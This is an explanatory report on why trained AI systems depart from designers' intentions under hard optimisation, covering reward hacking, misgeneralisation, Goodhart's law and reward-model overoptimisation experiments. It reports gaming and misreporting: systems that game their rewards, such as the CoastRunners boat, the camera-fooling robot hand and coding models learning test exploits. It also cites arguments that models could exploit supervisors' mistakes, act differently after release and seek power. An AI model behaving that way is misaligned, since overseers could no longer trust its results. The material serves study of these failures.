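# Why deep learning systems depart from human expectations when optimised hard, and what this means for high-stakes use

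## How deep learning systems are trained, and what people expect of them

In deep learning, engineers build software by training a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, rather than by writing the rules it follows. They choose some data and a score, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers a little at a time to improve the score. Chatbots, coding assistants and the strongest Go programs are all trained this way. Developers therefore control a system's behaviour only indirectly, through the data and the score they choose.

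The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something developers want but cannot measure at every step, such as a helpful answer or sound code. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training selects for a higher proxy score. Under strong pressure, a capable system can behave differently from what its designers intended, its testers predicted or its users assumed. Many of these departures do little harm, and some are welcome. The others are a concern, especially when people rely on a system where errors are severe or irreversible.

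In one of the best-known cases, OpenAI researchers in 2016 used reinforcement learning to train a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In reinforcement learning, the program makes attempts, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and the training procedure makes the moves that led to higher scores more likely next time. The rule the program uses to pick its moves, here a neural network, is called its policy. Human players see the aim of CoastRunners as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect how well the program raced. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the trained program instead steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other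 boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The learning algorithm had worked as designed, but the points it was trained to maximise were a poor measure of racing.

### The stages of training

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through a longer process that begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the training data for its model Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Pretraining gives the network a great deal of knowledge but does not make it an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, explains that a freshly pretrained model asked for the capital of France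 may respond with further questions about Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

The standard method for closing that gap took shape around 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs from the model for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, called the reward model, on the rankings to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards answers that scored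 well.

The effect was large enough that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers). But in that last step, the reward model judged the answers in place of the contractors, whose preferences were themselves a substitute for everybody else's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values at large.

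*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two refinements that are now common. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the model in training and the model it started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the penalty limits how much the model can change in pursuit of a higher score. Developers may also replace the human judges with another AI system because it is cheaper. The new model then learns from a second model's approximation of what people like.

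Where a computer can check an answer, developers don't need to rely on subjective judgements of quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests (small programs that check whether the code gives the right outputs), formal proofs, factual questions with a database behind them, and games. In the training loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model produces several candidate solutions to a question, a checking program gives each one a 1 or a 0, and the update makes the solutions that passed more likely and the failures less likely. A hybrid method, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls semi-verifiable, is used for tasks that are neither purely subjective nor fully checkable. A judge model answers yes or no for each criterion on a list, and a weighted sum of the answers becomes the reward.

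The order of the stages matters, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes. When Verma trained a small model to use a search engine, its first queries were all malformed, so every attempt failed and there was nothing to reinforce until a few hundred demonstrations had taught it the format. But a model that only imitates can at best match its demonstrator. With reinforcement learning, the model may find a method that appears in no demonstration, and training will reinforce that method if it scores well. This makes reinforcement learning attractive and also makes its results harder to predict. It is less clear how much novelty reinforcement learning adds. In Verma's small-scale runs, it mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems that the model solved at least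 once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

Automatic checking does not remove the proxy problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that with no learned reward model there is no reward-model error to exploit, so the only failure left is a solution that passes the check without being correct. But that failure covers many cases. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same mark to a careful derivation and to a guess with invented working. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent, so the score alone did not reveal the decline.

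### Whose expectation fails

"Unexpected" is a loose word, since designers, testers and users expect different things and can be wrong independently of each other.

A system's designer has an intention, but often nobody has fully written it down. The boat's designers wanted it to race and never thought to rule out circling in a lagoon. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps an informal one, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results.

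Testers usually predict how a system will behave by measuring it and assuming that the measurements will hold for later versions or new conditions. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) collects cases where that assumption failed. In one, researchers trained small networks on artificial logic and arithmetic problems. After 1,000 training steps the networks got every training example right and almost no new ones, which looks like memorisation. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the networks would not learn to solve new problems. But accuracy on new problems suddenly climbed at around 100,000 steps, and it was close to perfect by a million. A more familiar case is GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which nobody had trained it to do and which showed up clearly only in large models.

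Testers can also overestimate how much a model will cheat. The research group EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit to watch models learn to cheat. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers had expected. They suspect this is because they used the Qwen 3 model family, since models from another family, GPT-OSS, generalised cheating from one problem to the next much more readily. A forecast that holds for one model family may be of little use for another.

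Users form expectations of what a system can do from very few encounters. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this process in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* by asking people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showing them how it had done on a different question, and then asking about the first question again. They collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, they reasoned much as they would about another person, expecting anyone who can do college physics to be able to do school arithmetic.

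That inference is unreliable for language models. One of the models in the study, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic, and people who had seen the first answer had become more confident that it would get the second right. Vafa and colleagues prove in general form that a model at least as good as another on every question can still have a higher error rate in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If the second model's successes persuade people that it can do all of mathematics, they will also give it single-variable problems, and it will make errors at a higher rate than the first.

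The researchers then compared eight models, using a statistical model fitted to the survey in place of live respondents. On a measure of how well people's expectations matched the answers, GPT-4 came first, with 0.569, when users accepted a better-than-even chance of a right answer. When users demanded 99 percent confidence, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379, while Alpaca, a far weaker model, came first, with 0.392. The 0.013 gap between them is weak evidence that stronger models generally mislead people more, and all eight models are now old. Whatever the ranking, a model may mislead people because they extend trust from the questions they have seen to the ones they have not, and its strengths and weaknesses may be quite different from a person's.

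### Kinds of departure

Much of what surprises people is ordinary error, where the system is doing roughly the right task but makes mistakes. InstructGPT, for example, made up facts and failed to detect false premises in questions. On tasks where the answer should have contained only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that it invented material 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Errors like these tend to become rarer as training improves.

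Reward hacking is different because better training can make the problem worse. The system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as the boat did. This can happen even without a hand-written score. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

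In misgeneralisation the reward may be perfectly sound during training, and the trouble appears when conditions change. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, cite a toy game in which the reward came from opening boxes, and each box took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up every key was good play. The researchers then tested the agent with more keys than boxes. It went on collecting keys, skilfully, long after most of them had become useless. Had it merely blundered about in the new setting, that would have been a loss of competence and easy to spot. Instead it competently followed a rule that nobody had intended, one that had matched the right rule for as long as keys were scarce. (How models come to learn such rules is a subject for a later section.)

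In cases of misuse, the unwanted purpose is the user's, as when someone asks a model how to commit a crime and it gives a competent answer. InstructGPT did answer such questions, although its developers had not meant it to. Ngo and colleagues report a conjecture that the cause was misgeneralisation, meaning that the model had learned to be helpful in general, even where its developers would have wanted a refusal. The case shows how the categories overlap, since the user is misusing a system that is also departing from its developers' intention.

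Some surprises are welcome. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, astonished human experts with a pivotal move, the 37th, in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues compare this move with the behaviour of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In both cases training found a solution that the designers had not foreseen, but only AlphaGo's solution achieved what its designers wanted. The researchers place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad.

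Some cases are hard to classify. Amodei and colleagues mention an electronic circuit, designed by an evolutionary algorithm to keep time, that turned out to be a radio picking up regular signals from a nearby computer. The circuit passed its test, but it could keep time only while that computer was switched on.

### Where the worry comes from

The concern is older than deep learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, disputed the idea that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He then imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It would have to practise on war games, since nobody could give it enough real wars, and if the rules for winning the game did not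 match what the country wanted, it might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener thought speed made this worse, because people might not understand what a fast machine was doing until it was too late to step in. He wrote that they had therefore better be sure its purpose was "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener had very few working examples, but by 2016 there were many, and Amodei and colleagues used them to turn a philosophical warning into a list of engineering problems. They left out superintelligent machines, which they thought led to needless speculation, and wrote about a robot that cleans offices. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or shut off its camera because its designers reward it for seeing no mess. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning, or carry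 habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. Its owners also cannot inspect every item it throws away. One of the causes they named was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorted accidents by where the technical design had gone wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the five problems with real cases to find what such a scheme leaves out. This is a fair challenge, because a definition based on the designer's objective barely accounts for whoever decided to deploy the system.

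Steinhardt shifted the focus from design to forecasting, arguing that if models keep gaining abilities nobody trained them for, extending past trends will go wrong more and more often. A companion essay, *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), discusses a thought experiment in which a model behaves as its trainers wish during training and differently after release. Steinhardt thought exactly this scenario unlikely but was not much reassured, since something close to it could still occur.

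Ngo and colleagues then connected these ideas to the way developers build large models, by pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their position paper, they argue that if developers kept using this process until systems matched people at most intellectual work, it could produce policies that exploit their supervisors' mistakes, pursue unintended goals, and seek power to achieve them. They support parts of their case with experiments and acknowledge that other parts are conjecture about systems that did not exist when they wrote.

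## Why a proxy fails when it is pushed hard

The simplest way to put pressure on a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. A developer gives a model the same prompt n times, scores the n answers with a reward model and keeps the one that scores highest. A single sample applies no pressure, and each further sample adds a little. Since the network never changes, anything that goes wrong must come from the selection. This makes it easier to see how a score that works well on ordinary answers can fail on the highest-scoring ones.

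### Measuring the pressure

Selecting answers by proxy score changes how often each answer appears. A single sample has a 25 percent chance of coming from the top quarter of the model's possible answers, ranked by proxy score, while the highest-scoring of four samples has a 68 percent chance.

KL divergence, the quantity that developers use as a penalty during training, puts one number on the whole change. For each possible answer x, take the log of the ratio between its new probability P(x) and its old probability Q(x), then average these logs over answers from the new distribution:

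KL = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is 0.

For best-of-n the sum has a simple form. Let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One sample is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its density is 1 throughout. The best of n samples has density n × u^(n − 1), which piles up near 1 as n grows. The log of the ratio is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u, and under the new density the average of log u is −1/n. So, provided no two answers tie,

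KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went as far as n = 60,000, which is 10.0 nats. Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats.

KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation pressure within any one method, but it cannot compare the pressure that two different methods apply. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward models and found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence for a similar effect on the scores. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the previous step ended, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the score, for instance by coming to prefer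 one synonym to another, which raises the KL divergence without raising the proxy score or the true one. A tiny change in the right place, on the other hand, can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. When Gao and colleagues used the proxy score itself as the measure of pressure, the two methods looked much more alike.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975, when writing about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the more familiar version, about measures that become targets, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

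Neither version explains why proxies fail when they are optimised hard. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus some error, so anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for a high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will on average be worse players than their height suggests.

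The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches a range where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. That relationship may have been only an approximation, as when a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve, or conditions may be different in the new range. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately up to its design limit but too low beyond it, so forecasts based on its readings underestimate the damage from the most severe storms.

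The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when someone intervenes rather than just selecting from existing options. A planner who builds enough windmills where the wind is strongest will slow the wind. A teacher who raises the marks on a test improves the measure without improving the pupils' learning.

In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the measure to further their own goals. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

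These mechanisms often work together, and one feature of a proxy can cause several of them. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, it may learn to reward length even well past the point where extra words help, which is an extremal failure. If the longer answers were better only because their writers had more to say, padding adds length without adding quality, and the failure is causal. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments, because they judged the models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, but they warned that their results might not carry over to models that could.

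The difference between the regressional and extremal variants matters most for predicting failures. *Embedded Agency* compares it to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A statistician who knows roughly how large the error is can correct for regressional effects by discounting high scores. An extremal failure can involve a sharp change as optimisation pressure increases, and data from the ordinary range may show no sign of it.

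### Why noise alone cannot cause a collapse

A short calculation shows how mild the regressional variant is. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and the same variance. If an answer has a proxy score of 4, its expected true score is 2, because the true score and the error have the same distribution and are therefore expected to contribute equally to the total.

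If the variances differ, the split is in proportion to them:

expected true score = proxy score × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

In the equal-variance case, the best of 1,000 samples has an average proxy score of about 4.6 and an average true score of about 2.3. With 60,000 samples, the averages are roughly 6 and 3. The gap grows from 2.3 to 3, so anyone who takes the proxy at face value will be more disappointed. The extra samples still produce a better answer on average. Because the fraction in the formula is always positive, the true score rises with the proxy, though by less.

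Gao and colleagues prove this formula for a normal goal with independent normal error, and show that it holds approximately for any error distribution if the error stays within narrow bounds. In their experiments, however, the true score rose and then fell. They conclude that either the errors must break these assumptions or some other mechanism caused the fall, and they think extremal effects are the most likely explanation.

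Dropping independence does not by itself produce a collapse either. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the goal and the error be jointly normal with covariance c. In the limit of a high proxy threshold, the fraction becomes

(Var(goal) + c) / (Var(goal) + Var(error) + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance between the goal and the proxy, so if the two are positively correlated, the fraction is positive and the true score keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive correlation. A useful proxy can turn harmful only if its relationship with the goal changes across the range, and under a joint normal distribution that relationship is the same straight line everywhere.

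### A collapse with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model responds to a prompt with a good answer 49 percent of the time, a middling answer 49 percent of the time and a trick answer 2 percent of the time. The true values of these answers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy score is 60 percent true value and 40 percent a spurious feature that the raters happened to reward. The trick answer has so much of this feature that it gets the highest proxy score, 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the good answer and 0.48 for the middling one.

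This is a good proxy on the model's ordinary output, where its correlation with true value is 0.88. A tester who read 100 answers would find the trick in about two of them.

Applying pressure means multiplying each answer's share by exp(b × proxy score), then rescaling the shares so that they add up to 1. This rule gives exactly the policy that maximises the average proxy score minus a KL penalty with weight 1/b, so a larger b means a weaker penalty and more pressure. Gans gives the starting average of 0.743 and the limit of 0.4, and the values in between follow from the rule.

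| b | Good answer | Middling answer | Trick answer | KL (nats) | Mean proxy score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 91.8% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 0.61 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 300 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 94.3% | 3.51 | 0.639 | 0.429 |

The true value improves at first because the middling answer's proxy score is 0.14 below the good answer's, so even modest pressure removes it. The trick answer scores only 0.02 above the good one and starts out 24.5 times rarer, so it takes much more pressure to make it common. It becomes more common than the good answer when b reaches about 160. After that, nearly all the remaining gain in proxy score comes from replacing good answers with tricks.

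A developer who watched only the proxy would see it rise at every step and could not tell when the true value began to fall. The true value also collapses under best-of-n sampling. On the same three answers, its mean rises from 0.743 for one sample to 0.844 for four, then falls to 0.808 for ten and 0.466 for a hundred.

### Benign, weak and strong failure

With only three answers, optimising harder can lower the average true score only as far as 0.4. A language model can produce a practically endless variety of text. Theorists study that case by letting the optimisation pressure grow without limit and asking where the average true score ends up.

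Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes by taking the options whose proxy score clears some bar, then raising the bar. If the proxy stays correlated with the goal among these options, and their average true score approaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. In the benign regime, the correlation fades to zero but the average true score still approaches its maximum. In the weak regime, the average true score stays below some ceiling short of the maximum, so further optimisation eventually stops helping. In the strong regime, the average true score falls to its minimum.

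The terminology is not settled. El-Mhamdi and Hoang earlier used "weak" for a correlation among the top scorers that goes to zero and "strong" for one that turns negative. The normal case is weak by their definition and benign by the newer one. The newer definitions are easier to use because they describe what happens to the true score.

When the error is independent of the goal, the regime depends on the tails of their distributions, meaning how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. Human height is light-tailed, and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

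To see why the tail matters, suppose two answers have true values of 1 and 0, and the proxy score must reach a certain threshold. The better answer needs an error of at least the threshold minus 1, while the worse one needs an error of at least the full threshold. The table shows how many times more likely the better answer is to reach the threshold under three error distributions: a normal with standard deviation 1, an exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³.

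| Bar | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 290 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

If the error is normally distributed, raising the bar separates good answers from bad ones increasingly well, because each extra unit of lucky error is less likely than the last. If the error is exponential, a good answer's advantage stays the same however high the bar is, so raising it doesn't help. If the error follows a power law, the advantage shrinks as the bar rises, and at a bar of 100 a good answer is only 1.03 times as likely to pass as a bad one. An answer that scores 100 almost certainly does so because of a rare, large error, which is nearly as likely for a bad answer as for a good one.

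El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for particular distributions of the goal and the error. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average true score rises to a plateau as selection becomes stricter. When the error follows a power law, the average true score rises, then falls sharply to its level without selection. During the fall, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, because a poor answer needs a bigger error to pass the selection threshold, and under a power law bigger errors tend to overshoot it by more.

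With normal distributions, by contrast, even the loss of correlation is extremely slow. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the proxy remains informative among the top scorers until selection keeps only about one option in 5 × 10²¹. A heavy-tailed error does no harm if the goal has an even heavier tail, because an extreme score is then more likely to reflect extreme quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated one example where both follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail, and the harm appeared only when selection kept about one option in four million. These regimes describe what eventually happens as selection becomes stricter, and a developer may stop long before then.

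### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers use a KL penalty on the assumption that a model which stays close to its starting point cannot go far wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this assumption fails when the proxy score is heavy-tailed. For any such score with a finite mean, there are policies with both an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

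In the power law from the table, a score above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand, while keeping everything else in proportion, increases the average score by about 1.5 and makes the new distribution diverge from the original by only about 0.013 nats. Raising the probability of a score above a million to one in a million also increases the average by about 1.5, with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. These rare scores are so high that a policy hardly has to change to exploit them. With a normal distribution, raising the mean by one standard deviation requires a divergence of at least half a nat, and raising it by ten requires at least 50.

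If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the original model also has almost the same average true value. It can therefore get an enormous proxy score while being no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although their definition requires only that optimisation fails to increase the true value.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Under an ordinary penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, and the true value might grow with them. They are more worried about developers who hold KL to a fixed limit. Once the average score is large, a policy can then gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can stay within the limit by letting the quality of its other answers slip.

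One remedy is to cap the reward, which removes the tail. But if the true goal is heavy-tailed, the cap introduces a new error. A trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### When errors are worse for bad answers

Optimising a proxy works much better when its error has light tails and is independent of the true value. If pressure multiplies each share by exp(b × proxy score), and the proxy is the true value plus an error, the multiplier equals exp(b × true value) times exp(b × error). When the true value and the error are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of true values, which changes exactly as it would if the proxy were perfect. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided the true value has no upper bound.

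All of this depends on independence, which there is little reason to expect. In Gans's example, the true value collapsed even though no score exceeded 0.64, because the spurious feature was strongest in the worst answer.

A weaker condition that would suffice is hard to find. Even a light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of quality is not enough, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. The true value is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for answers between −1 and 1, and zero for all other answers. The proxy is therefore exact for excellent answers, but these are so rare that a very high score nearly always belongs to an average answer with a large error, and the mean true value of the top scorers never exceeds 1.

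El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a much worse case, in which the error again averages zero and has the same variance at every true score, so the usual checks reveal no problem. Only the shape of the error's tail varies, growing heavier as the true score gets worse. Strong selection then favours the low true scores, where extreme errors are most common, and the average true score falls without limit.

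Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a related case in which the true value is never negative and averages 1. The error follows a power law, with large errors concentrated among options of low true value. As the bar rises, the average true value of the options that clear it falls towards zero, the lowest it can be. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², a bar at ten times the smallest possible error leaves an average true value of around 0.01. If it falls as 1/x³, a lighter tail, the average is around 0.001. Lighter tails make the proxy safer when the error is independent of the true value, but they make it worse in this construction because an error of a given size is a surer sign of a bad option.

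The assumptions differ enough between results that it helps to see them side by side.

| Result | Goal | Error | Independent? | Average true score under unlimited pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Yes | Levels off below the maximum |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law with finite variance | Yes | Rises, then returns to its starting value |
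| Kwa and colleagues | Finite mean, tail much lighter than the error's | Heavy-tailed, with a mild regularity condition | Yes | Returns to its starting value |
| Kwa and colleagues | Finite mean, no upper limit | Tail lighter than any exponential | Yes | Rises without limit |
| Kwa and colleagues, with a weakening KL penalty | Light-tailed, no upper limit | Light-tailed | Yes | Rises without limit |
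| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Normal | Normal, with smaller variance than the goal | No | Rises without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Exponential | Power law, largest where the goal is low | No | Falls to its minimum |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Negative, with an exponential tail | Power law, heaviest where the goal is worst | No | Falls without limit |

### Which case applies to real systems

None of these theorems fits a language model exactly. A model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. A heavy-tailed distribution may still describe the scores well over the range that matters.

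Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were close to normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens also looked roughly normal with the other, smaller model, but were ambiguous with Starling. Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for text with the highest possible reward. If a policy produced the best text they found 1 percent of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence would exceed 13 nats because the text is so improbable. The heavy-tailed theorem describes exploits that raise reward greatly with little KL divergence, and the search found none. However, it covered only a small fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed a rarer exploit with a higher reward.

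If reward models' errors are light-tailed, the collapse that Gao and colleagues observed needs a different explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors may depend on the quality of the answer, so a policy optimised towards high error may end up with features that people actively dislike, as with the trick answer. They also allow for other possibilities, such as OpenAI's reward models having heavier-tailed errors than the open ones. Dependence seems the better guess, because it needs no unusual assumptions. A reward model learns mostly from ordinary answers, and there is no reason for its mistakes about strange answers to be spread evenly between good and bad ones.

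Heavy-tailed errors may be more likely when a system affects the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to like whatever they have been watching. The designers' measure of satisfaction was correct except that it underestimated the strength of this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Yet the candidate with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best candidate had a true score of 56,539. The errors appeared to be heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users tends to cause this, though they do not regard one toy model as strong evidence.

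A developer would need to know how the proxy's error behaves among the highest-scoring outputs, and whether it is larger for bad outputs than for good ones. Measuring either requires the true score, which the proxy stands in for. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest studying the tails of the proxies' own distributions, which developers can observe, and combining several proxies so that their errors partly cancel. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further, arguing that the optimisation of general-purpose systems needs a fixed limit because nobody can know in advance the point at which the proxy will fail. In experiments, researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a goal they know how to score.

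## How the failure has been measured in language models

Overoptimisation is the range in which the true score falls as the proxy score rises. Human judgements are the obvious true score to measure it with, but they are expensive, and the effects are so small that a reliable curve would need a great many of them. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead of people. They defined the better answer as the one this "gold" model preferred, so they could find the true score of any answer almost for free.

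### The founding experiment

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to score pairs of answers from a language model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, which produced 100,000 comparisons. They kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward, which was not used in the optimisation.

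As the pressure increased, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Two short formulas fit the gold reward well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and set the original model's gold reward to 0. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β how quickly further optimisation reduces them. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

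Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, it is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The other entries in the table follow by substitution.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | e^(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
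| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

KL is much harder to accumulate with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning, so the last row makes reinforcement learning look more forgiving than it is in practice. If the gold reward peaks at the best of 100 samples, the formula implies that the gain would vanish only at about 5 million samples. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so if the gold reward peaks after 1,000 steps, the gain would vanish after about 2,700, an overshoot a developer could easily make.

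Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several on their own data, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence for them. Their one real prediction came from the best-of-n formula, which they chose when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000. It held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. This was a modest extrapolation, since it raised the maximum d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

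They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and their extrapolations were too low at high KL. This is a problem because developers usually have only the proxy score.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. With best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. With reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size and only β changed. Gao and colleagues could use these trends to predict the peak gold reward for reward models of different sizes.

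More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and the larger ones did not need noticeably fewer to pass this threshold. Training small reward models four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

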